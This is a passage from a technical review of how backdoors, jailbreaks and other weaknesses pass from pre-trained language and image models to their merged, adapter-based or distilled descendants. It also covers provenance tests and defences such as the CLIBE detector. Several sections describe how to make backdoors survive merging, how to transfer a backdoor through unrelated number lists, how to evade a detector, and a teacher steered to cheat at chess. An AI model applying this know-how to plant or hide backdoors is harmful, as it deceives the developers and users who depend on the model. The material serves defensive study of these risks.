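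Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, found that such patches also work on merged models made entirely from clean descendants. Part of BadMerging's success therefore comes from an ordinary adversarial attack on the shared ancestor, which requires no poisoned sibling. The poisoned weights still add much to the attack's success, since the full attack succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, compared with at most 52.3% for the patch alone.

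The backdoor can also affect a task the attacker's model was never trained on. In one test, the attacker supplied a CIFAR-100 classifier, and the trigger made the merged model label pictures of other cars as an Acura RL. The success rate was 89.2% to 96.3%, although the attacker had only five pictures of that car and did not know the task's other labels. In the main tests, poisoning changed the merged model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

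Merging more models weakened BadMerging only slightly when the models were fine-tuned on different tasks. With task arithmetic, its success rate fell from 100% with two tasks to 92.5% with eight. The weight changes from fine-tuning on different tasks were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.042, so the clean models did little to cancel the backdoor.

Merging several models trained for the same task diluted the backdoor more. Pawlak and colleagues merged one poisoned model with nine clean ones, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The BadNets attack then succeeded only 0.2% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on ImageNet-100, while the BadMerging attack succeeded 27.3% and 84.0% of the time, respectively.

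They then made the backdoor more durable by subtracting the weights of several clean models from those of the poisoned model and keeping only the differences that had the same sign for every clean model. This raised BadMerging's success rates to 97.2% and almost 100%. Keeping an equal number of randomly chosen differences raised them only to 35.9% and 92.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the consistent ones. The method also raised BadNets's success rates to 12.2% and 29.5%.

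All these experiments used CLIP image models. Pawlak and colleagues say that their results may not apply to large language models.

### Shared adapters

Language model developers often share low-rank adapters instead of whole models because the files are much smaller. An adapter is a weight change, BA, so a poisoned adapter puts its backdoor into any copy of the ancestor that someone adds it to.

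Users can also combine adapters, for example one for mathematics and one for programming. The way they do this determines how much of the backdoor remains. Adding both changes gives

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

which keeps each at full strength. Averaging the two changes halves them. If the user instead averages the thin matrices separately and then multiplies them, the result is

W + ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂).

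This keeps only a quarter of each original change and adds two mixed terms that neither developer trained.

*LoRATK* (2024) tested a poisoned programming adapter merged with a clean mathematics adapter. After merging, a backdoor that inserted the attacker's chosen content succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 0% when both adapters were clean. This is a single combination of two adapters, and merging ten might weaken the backdoor much more.

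### Learning from a sibling's outputs

A developer may also train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. If the text contains unwanted behaviour, the student may learn it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In a typical experiment, researchers tell the teacher to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. If the student started from the same model as the teacher, it often becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

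Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical argument, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise as an account based on a shared start. Its core is short. Let the student start at w₀ and let the teacher's weights be w₀ + d. Let J be the Jacobian at w₀, the matrix that describes how each output on the training prompts responds to each weight. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A student that minimises half the squared difference takes a first step of

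s = η · JᵀJd,

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

d · s = η · dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect, to this approximation, on the outputs used for training. The prompts can be about anything. Lists of numbers are enough if loving owls has slightly changed how the teacher continues them.

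The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A student with different initial weights has a different Jacobian, K, so the part of its step that comes from the teacher's trait is proportional to KᵀJd. The inner product of that part with d is proportional to (Kd) · (Jd), which can be negative. The student also has to imitate every other difference between the two original models, which may outweigh the trait's effect.

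### What the argument does not prove

Moving towards the teacher overall does not guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait. Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher has changed them by d = (−3, 2). Let the derivatives of the training output with respect to the weights be J = (1, 2). Then Jd = 1, and the student's step is proportional to (1, 2). The inner product of (1, 2) with d is 1, which is positive, so the student moves towards the teacher overall, as the argument requires. But if the trait grows when the first weight falls, it has grown in the teacher and shrinks in the student.

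This can't happen if the teacher's change was one small gradient step towards the trait, because the trait then grows fastest along d. Real teachers take many steps, and their final change doesn't have to point in the direction in which the trait grows fastest. The student takes many steps too, and J changes as its weights move.

The training method also matters. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so in the example it would be proportional to (1, 1), whose inner product with d is −1. An adapter that could change only the first weight would give a step proportional to (1, 0), whose inner product with d is −3. Since most experiments on subliminal learning use low-rank adapters, the argument makes their results plausible but doesn't guarantee them.

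The derivation also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, which for a language model are the probabilities of every possible next token. Ordinary training text contains only one token drawn from those probabilities at each position. The average over many draws carries the same information, but a small sample may be too noisy to reveal it.

### A backdoor in lists of numbers

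Early experiments on subliminal learning mostly transferred simple preferences. A backdoor is harder to transfer because the student must acquire both the hidden behaviour and its trigger. In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested backdoor transfer in *Beyond Owls*, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. They fine-tuned three teachers to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names from their training data, and never for prompts with male names or no names.

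The teachers then continued lists of numbers. The researchers kept about 90,000 answers that were much more likely to come from the teacher than from the original model, and trained students on them. Although the data contained no names or French, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names. The rate was 20.2% for female names the teachers hadn't seen in training, so the students hadn't just learned to respond to particular names.

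The size of the effect varied, with rates of 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% for the three students. It also depended heavily on how the researchers trained them:

- **Probabilities instead of text.** The three students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next token. A student trained only on the numbers themselves needed 50 times as many lists, 4.5 million in all, and reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5% at the end. It gave no French answers until it had seen about 3.4 million examples. Its teacher was also different, so the comparison is not exact.
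- **Adapters on fewer layers.** The main experiment used rank-8 adapters only on the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. When both teacher and student had rank-8 adapters on all the main layers, the rate never exceeded 1.0%. Reducing the rank to 1 brought it back up to 3.5%.

These conditions favour the attacker. A developer who downloads a dataset normally gets text rather than another model's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues also acknowledge that restricting adapters to attention layers is not standard practice. But an attacker could, like the researchers, choose the most effective examples before publishing a dataset.

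Other traits transferred with less help. The team fine-tuned a larger Qwen model to count letters, then trained a student on its ordinary text answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when both models had adapters only on the attention layers. The student could already count letters to some extent, which may explain why this was easier than transferring a new rule.

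A tendency to cheat also passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The researchers steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on this teacher's probabilities for lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers not steered to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

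### Whether the models must share a start

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different original models. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result when they trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers. It scored 9.5% on letter counting, while a control student trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers scored 9.3%. Training the Nemotron model directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

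Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the numbers carry the trait through accidental connections in the model's weights. For instance, the number 87 might be linked to owls in one model but not in another. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in animal preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

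If the numbers carried the trait through meaningful associations, noise should have weakened the transfer. The result therefore supports the idea that shared accidents can carry a trait, but it doesn't rule out other ways. Giving the teacher and student different noise would be a useful further test, because their accidents would differ while the meaningful associations stayed largely in place.

Tang and colleagues found that traits can transfer between models that don't share a starting point. They worked mainly with Pythia models of 160 million weights, which let them vary the initial random weights and the order of the pre-training data separately. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and trained control students on numbers from models with no added preference. The table shows how many student runs ended with a stronger preference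 than every control, and the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among those runs. The OLMo models are from another family and have about a billion weights.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
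| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same pre-trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Only the "same pre-trained model" rows describe siblings. In every other row, the models were pre-trained separately, even if they started from the same random weights.

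The transfer between unrelated Pythia models is weak but unlikely to be chance. If the teachers had no effect, the share of runs that beat every control would rarely exceed about 2%, but it was 19%. The median gain of 0.8 points covers only those runs, so the typical effect was smaller. An experiment with only a few students could easily miss it. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

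The OLMo results suggest that shared initial weights are not special in themselves. Models that shared only their pre-training data did slightly better than models that shared only their initial weights. Sharing the finished pre-trained model helped far more than either.

One possible explanation is that some of the signal is simple enough for an unrelated model to pick up. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched how often the teacher used each number but were otherwise random. In Pythia models, students trained on these lists gained 40% to 92% as much of the teacher's preference as students trained on the teacher's real lists, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. These tests used students that shared the teacher's pre-trained model, so they don't show that number frequencies also carry preferences between unrelated models.

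The advantage of a shared ancestor was much less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of them the student learned more from an unrelated teacher than from one made from its own original model. But these probabilities included the probability of the word "bear", so the signal was not entirely hidden. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names left almost no transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

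A simple preference can therefore pass between models without a shared start, but a shared start made transfer through numbers much stronger in these experiments. They don't show whether a backdoor can pass without one, because the Nemotron test involved letter counting and Tang and colleagues studied only preferences for animals, trees and colours.

### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from low-rank adapters (LoRA). In their experiments with a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, transfer was strongest at a middle rank, which was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared when they updated all the weights.

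Tang and colleagues found a counterexample when they fully fine-tuned Pythia students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred dogs or lions. With plain gradient descent, the teachers' preference transferred to the students, though less strongly than with adapters. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, it did not transfer at any of eight learning rates, which agrees with Nief and colleagues. These results fit the mathematical argument, which covers plain gradient descent but not Adam.

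The claim that subliminal learning is only an artefact of adapters is therefore too strong. The claim may still roughly hold in ordinary practice, because full fine-tuning commonly uses Adam or AdamW, and the plain gradient descent runs that transferred a preference also made the students noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies that found transfer under full fine-tuning. One used far more data, and the other used Adam and a teacher whose preference came from steering its internal activations.

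Results also differ between studies of similar models. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe found that nearly all of a Llama 3.1 student's answers named the teacher's animal. Both studies used low-rank adapters, so other training details must matter.

One such detail is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a user's message. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers about its favourite animal. With Qwen's default prompt, it did so in 0.9%, below the original model's 8.9%.

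A company that deploys a contaminated model with its own system prompt may therefore never see the trait. But a safety test could also miss it if the test's prompt differs from the one in the training data.

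## What weakens the transfer, and what it costs

A developer can keep the ancestor secret, which makes it harder for an attacker to choose a good surrogate. Heavier fine-tuning may remove some inherited weaknesses, and a more robust ancestor has fewer to pass on. The developer can also search the model for backdoors and try to remove them.

### Finding the ancestor from a model's answers

A company that doesn't name its model's ancestor may still reveal it through the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this that requires only the ability to send prompts. The tester sends the same random, unfinished sentences to the target, the suspected ancestors and a set of unrelated control models, then compares the first token each model produces for each sentence. A suspect counts as the ancestor only if it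 agrees with the target significantly more often than every other model does.

Suppose a suspect agrees with the target on 40% of 1,000 prompts, and the closest control agrees on 30%. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 tries. If the rates were 32% and 30%, the gap would not be statistically significant with 1,000 prompts, but it would be with 10,000.

The researchers ran the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the true ancestors, and 90% to 95% of the ancestors it identified were correct. Using more prompts found more ancestors but also produced more false matches, because the test began to detect slight similarities between unrelated models. Choosing prompts on which the public models' outputs differ reduced the number needed to 500, with similar accuracy.

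With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct attributions fell to 55% on one set of models and to below 10% on the other, which included specialised medical and programming models.

A model has several ancestors if its developer started from someone else's fine-tuned model. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, look for all of them by repeatedly setting aside the candidate closest to the target, until the remaining candidates are about equally distant. In one test, two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors. The set-aside group included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

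For image classifiers, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, used much the same idea as the early attacks on frozen layers. For each candidate ancestor, they took a photograph and generated a different-looking image that produced nearly the same features in that candidate. A classifier that inherited those features should give both images the same label.

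They tried seven candidates on 126 classifiers with frozen inherited layers. Using only each classifier's final label, they identified every ancestor with 50 pairs of images per candidate, or 700 queries per classifier. Accuracy generally fell as developers fine-tuned more of the network. It was 66% when the developer had discarded the last two blocks of inherited layers. They also wrongly identified an ancestor for 10 of 54 classifiers that came from none of the candidates.

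Clues that are easier to collect can mislead. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise related models from the number of tokens that a service counts in each prompt. The method was perfect on the models used to develop it. On new models, it gave a usable measurement only half the time, and when it did, it recognised only half of the related pairs. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models' answers change when the tester alters the same question in the same ways, and it outperformed earlier methods that need no training.

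### Finding the ancestor from the weights

An auditor with access to the weights can get a much firmer answer. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, a unit usually pairs with the unit in the same position, because both models inherited the same arrangement. In models with different random starts, the pairing is random. A random pairing of just ten units would match every position about once in 3.6 million tries, and language models have thousands of hidden units in each layer.

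The researchers compared 21 models with the same seven-billion-parameter Llama architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210. One descendant had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor. The test did not label two models as related when they shared training data but started from different random weights.

A developer can defeat this version by reordering the hidden units, as in the defence that Tan and colleagues proposed against jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In Llama-style models, two weight matrices in each block feed the same hidden units, so reordering one requires reordering the other in the same way. The second test checks whether a single reordering aligns both. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward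 layers with a newly trained layer.

Comparing internal representations is less reliable. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that three methods of this kind classified 71% to 100% of unrelated pairs as related. Part of the problem is a statistical bias. With 200 inputs and 8,192 features, centred kernel alignment gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. The same bias may have inflated the scores of up to 0.99 that Gupta and colleagues found for unrelated language models, since they compared only 100 texts.

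Even after the correction, seven unrelated language models had an average similarity of 0.69, probably because models trained on similar text learn similar representations. Tang and colleagues instead measured how strongly each layer changes the representation it receives. Their method separated 98 related pairs from 672 unrelated ones without error.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family from its refusal vectors, the internal directions associated with refusing a request. The method matched all 76 descendants tested to the correct family out of six. If the parts of a model that produce refusals survive fine-tuning well enough to identify its family, jailbreaks that exploit those parts may still work after fine-tuning too.

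### How much secrecy protects

Keeping the ancestor secret is a weak defence on this evidence. An attacker needs a few hundred to a few thousand queries to identify it, and has to do so only once for each product. Fine-tuned models are also concentrated in a few families, which shortens the list of candidates. An attacker can also skip identifying the ancestor and try attacks made on several likely ones.

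Secrecy may work better for a large commercial chatbot than these results suggest. The tests based on answers used models with at most four billion weights and relied on them continuing an unfinished sentence. A chatbot that adds its own instructions to every prompt may reveal less.

A developer could also try to disguise the model. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test their method against this, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) criticises the field for testing mostly against ordinary changes rather than deliberate evasion. The available results suggest that disguise is difficult when the tester keeps the test inputs private. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), someone who knew the exact test prompts and expected answers could train a model to escape detection, but someone who knew only the general method almost never could. A developer hiding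 from an attacker knows only the general method, because the attacker chooses the prompts. *SELF* (2025) tried to disguise a model's weights by fine-tuning and found that this ruined the model's usefulness before it changed the fingerprint much.

Secrecy also hinders defenders. When someone finds a backdoor or a reliable jailbreak in a popular model, other organisations need to know which of their systems descend from it. Nikolić and colleagues propose using their test to identify these systems so that a company can withdraw, retrain or protect them. The company can query the flawed ancestor and the controls once, then reuse their answers for every system it checks. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) aims to recover the whole family tree, including which model came first, without the owners' help.

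Errors matter more in this setting than they do to an attacker, who loses only some time by picking the wrong ancestor. At 90% to 95% precision, 5 to 10 of every 100 systems that the tests link to the flawed model would be unrelated to it, and a company might retrain them unnecessarily. The tests may therefore work best as a first screening, followed by a comparison of weights where the owner allows it.

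### Fine-tuning further from the ancestor

More extensive fine-tuning sometimes reduces transfer. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, full fine-tuning protected the house-number classifier much better than training small added modules did. A higher learning rate weakened Kurita and colleagues' backdoor but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. However, a fine-tuned model that diverges from its pre-trained model can also develop new weaknesses.

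Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked this process in 231 image classifiers. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained model with seven methods and repeatedly attacked each descendant during training, using its own weights. The attack could change each pixel by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for most methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%.

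The researchers suggest that the model first adapts its inherited features to the new task, then gains its last few points of accuracy by relying on fragile patterns in the new data. The loss was small on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the pre-training data, and much larger on tasks such as distinguishing 200 bird species.

To compare methods, they plotted the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack that each method reached, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. The table gives the areas for five of the methods. Areas can be compared only within a column.

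| What the developer trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the constants added in each layer (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Small inserted modules (Compacter) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Only the last layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Every weight | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

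Methods that change a small number of weights throughout the network gave the best results. Full fine-tuning was never the best, and training only the last layer was usually the worst. When the pictures changed in style, for example from photographs to sketches, full fine-tuning reached 73% accuracy, compared with 61% for training only the last layer.

Li and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model in which updating more weights makes a classifier rely on weaker, more fragile features, but the experiments are much better evidence. The argument fails for full fine-tuning, where the update in their model doubles every weight. Doubling every weight leaves all of the classifier's answers unchanged, so it can't make the classifier more fragile.

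These experiments measure direct attacks, so they don't show how well attacks made on the ancestor would work. A fully fine-tuned model could be easier to fool with attacks made using its own weights but harder to fool with attacks made using its ancestor's. The experiments do show a conflict between two kinds of protection, because stopping fine-tuning early preserves more resistance to direct attacks but keeps the model closer to the public ancestor.

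A more drastic option is to reset some inherited layers and retrain them. At the extreme, the developer trains the whole model from scratch and keeps nothing from the pre-trained model. In the comparison by Zhang, Sang and colleagues, training from scratch reduced ordinary accuracy almost not at all on CIFAR-10 but a great deal on pictures of pets. Most developers fine-tune because they have too little data to avoid such a loss when training from scratch.

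### Starting from a robust ancestor

A developer can instead start from an ancestor whose features are hard for attackers to disturb. Adversarial training produces such models by including adversarial examples in the training data. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves how much this protects a descendant in which only a new linear last layer is trained.

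Let g(x) be the ancestor's features for an input x, and let the descendant's score for class j be Wⱼ · g(x). Suppose the descendant answers y, and an attack moves the features by Δ. The lead of class y over class j then changes by

(W_y − Wⱼ) · Δ,

which can't be larger than ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖ · ‖Δ‖. The answer therefore stays the same if, for every other class j,

‖Δ‖ < (lead of y over j) / ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖.

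For example, if y's score is 3 points higher than j's and ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖ is 2, the attacker must move the features by at least 1.5 to raise j's score above y's. If no allowed change to the image can do this, no allowed attack can succeed, whether the attacker makes it on the ancestor, a sibling or the descendant itself.

The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse. Even if an attack can move the features by 2, the fine-tuned model's answer may not change, because the movement may be in a direction that doesn't matter for the task. Models fine-tuned from a fragile pre-trained model therefore aren't necessarily fragile.

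A second theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss on any set of images. The limit is a constant multiplied by the size of the last layer's weights and by the average distance the attacker can move the features. For a CIFAR-10 classifier built on an ancestor trained on CIFAR-100, the limit was 8.6, while the actual rise was 0.74. The limit is loose, but it suggests a simple precaution, which is to penalise large weights in the last layer. When the researchers did this, the rise fell to 0.46.

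They then compared training only the last layer with fine-tuning every weight, starting from two adversarially trained ancestors. The table gives accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and buildings.

| Ancestor's training data | New task | Only the last layer: ordinary / attacked | Every weight: ordinary / attacked |
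|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

With the CIFAR-100 ancestor, freezing the inherited layers preserved much more robustness than full fine-tuning but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. With the ImageNet ancestor, full fine-tuning did better on both measures. The small CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images, enlarged to fit the model, were very different from the photographs used to train it to resist attacks.

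Before fine-tuning, a developer can check for this problem without labels by measuring how far an attack moves the ancestor's features on the new images. For the ImageNet ancestor, the average movement was 1.27 on its original data, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Datasets with larger movements lost more robustness when only the last layer was new. The measurement did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning, which changes the features.

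The formal guarantee also covers fewer images than the experiments suggest are safe. Of the CIFAR-10 images classified with the CIFAR-100 ancestor, 42.2% survived the attack, but only 13.4% met the guarantee's condition. All the images that met the condition survived.

The main expense is adversarial pre-training, which requires the developer to generate attacks throughout training. Nern and colleagues suggest that this expense is why the builders of very large models had not adopted it. Li and colleagues cite later attempts to preserve robustness during fine-tuning, either by choosing better initial values for the new weights or by combining adversarial training with adapters. These methods could help developers who can't pre-train a robust model, but they still require a suitable pre-trained model or extra training.

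### Detecting a backdoor by changing the weights

A robust ancestor may still contain a backdoor, because resistance to small changes in the input doesn't rule out a hidden response to a planted trigger. The trigger itself is hard to find if it is a writing style or a type of sentence instead of a fixed word. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for such backdoors through the model's weights.

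The method relies on a difference between clean and backdoored models. A backdoored classifier contains units that push its answer towards the attacker's label but stay inactive on ordinary text. A small change to the weights can activate these units without the trigger. A change of the same size should have a less consistent effect in a clean model.

To test a text classifier, the defender picks two labels, such as "toxic" and "harmless", and collects ordinary toxic texts. The defender then makes a small change to the weights of one attention layer so that the model labels a few of these texts harmless. The defender checks whether the changed model also mislabels the other toxic texts, and how far it shifts each one towards "harmless". If nearly all of them shift by a similar amount, the model probably has a backdoor. The defender repeats this for every pair of labels and uses the most suspicious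 result.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models built on BERT and RoBERTa. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoored models found, was above 0.95. It still found at least 80% of the backdoored models when their triggers worked only about 80% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to evade the detector. The first varied the model's confidence on texts with the trigger, so that these texts no longer moved together. The second put the clean pre-trained weights back into the layer that the detector changes. The third hid the backdoor in earlier layers. They report that the detector withstood all three because it checks every pair of labels and responds to the combined effect of all the model's weights.

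The method needs ordinary texts for each label, but no clean copy of the model and no example of the trigger. The defender can take the texts from a public collection or generate them with a language model, and results barely changed when 20% of the texts contained the trigger. The number of checks grows from 2 for a two-label classifier to 9,900 for one with 100 labels.

Chatbots are harder to test because they have no fixed set of labels. The researchers worked around this by attaching a toxicity classifier to the output of a text generator, which let them detect toxic-text backdoors in both full models and low-rank adapters. They had difficulty extending the method to backdoors that make a model produce one fixed passage. A defender must also know what kind of harmful output to look for, and an attacker could choose something less obvious, such as flawed code.

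### Mixing a backdoor away

A developer who detects a backdoor may have already spent a lot on training the model. They can try to save it by averaging its weights with those of other models, hoping to keep the useful changes while weakening or removing the backdoor.

Averaging the poisoned model with clean siblings can weaken a backdoor planted in that model alone, until the correct label scores highest again. But averaging doesn't dilute a backdoor that all the siblings inherited from their ancestor. If the trigger adds 8 points to the score of the attacker's label in each sibling, it also adds about 8 points in their average.

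Even when only one sibling has a backdoor, whether merging removes it depends on how the attacker designed it. When Pawlak and colleagues merged one poisoned model with nine clean ones, an ordinary backdoor almost disappeared, but one designed to survive merging often still worked. Nine clean models for the same task is a lot to require for such partial protection.

Mixing the poisoned model with a clean pre-trained model has a similar limitation. If a service provider's fine-tuning introduced the backdoor, the public pre-trained model is clean and close enough in weight space to mix in directly. If the pre-trained model was itself poisoned, the developer needs a clean copy from before the poisoning. A clean model from another family won't work, because averaging the weights of separately trained models usually produces a model that performs badly.

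A curved path of low loss can avoid that last problem because it can join models that have no shared ancestor. The defender trains the path on clean data so that every model along it performs the normal task well. Nothing in this training preserves a backdoor, so a model from the middle of the path may have lost it. The method is most promising when the two end models are clean or have different backdoors. If both respond to the same trigger, the models between them may too.

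Clean data also matters because training the path on data in which some examples contain the trigger and the attacker's label can preserve the backdoor. Without the trigger, the defender can measure only ordinary accuracy along the path, which doesn't show where the backdoor has disappeared. Moving further from both end models is probably safer, but it may also reduce accuracy.

### Whether cheap fine-tuning requires shared weaknesses

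Fine-tuning takes little compute because the pre-trained model's features already suit many tasks. The fine-tuned model keeps most of those features, so attacks made on the pre-trained model also work on it. Most of these defences lose some of the benefit of fine-tuning because they lengthen training, lower accuracy or require extra models.

The clearest exception is the model fine-tuned from the ImageNet ancestor for the Intel Image task. The developer trained only the last layer and left every inherited weight unchanged, yet the model classified 91.2% of ordinary images and 85.3% of attacked images correctly. A descendant can therefore stay as close as possible to its ancestor and still resist attack. But the same kind of fine-tuning from the same ancestor gave no protection on Fashion-MNIST.

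This result shows that a model can stay close to its ancestor without being easy to attack, but it doesn't show that closeness stops helping attacks transfer. Although fewer attacks succeed against a robust ancestor, any attack that moves its features will move a frozen descendant's features by exactly the same amount.

To separate closeness from transfer, researchers would need descendants that are equally accurate and equally easy to attack directly, but differ in how well attacks carry over from the ancestor. Tan and colleagues' secretly rearranged models come nearest to this. But without direct attacks on those models, we can't tell whether the defence blocked the transfer or just made the models harder to jailbreak in general.
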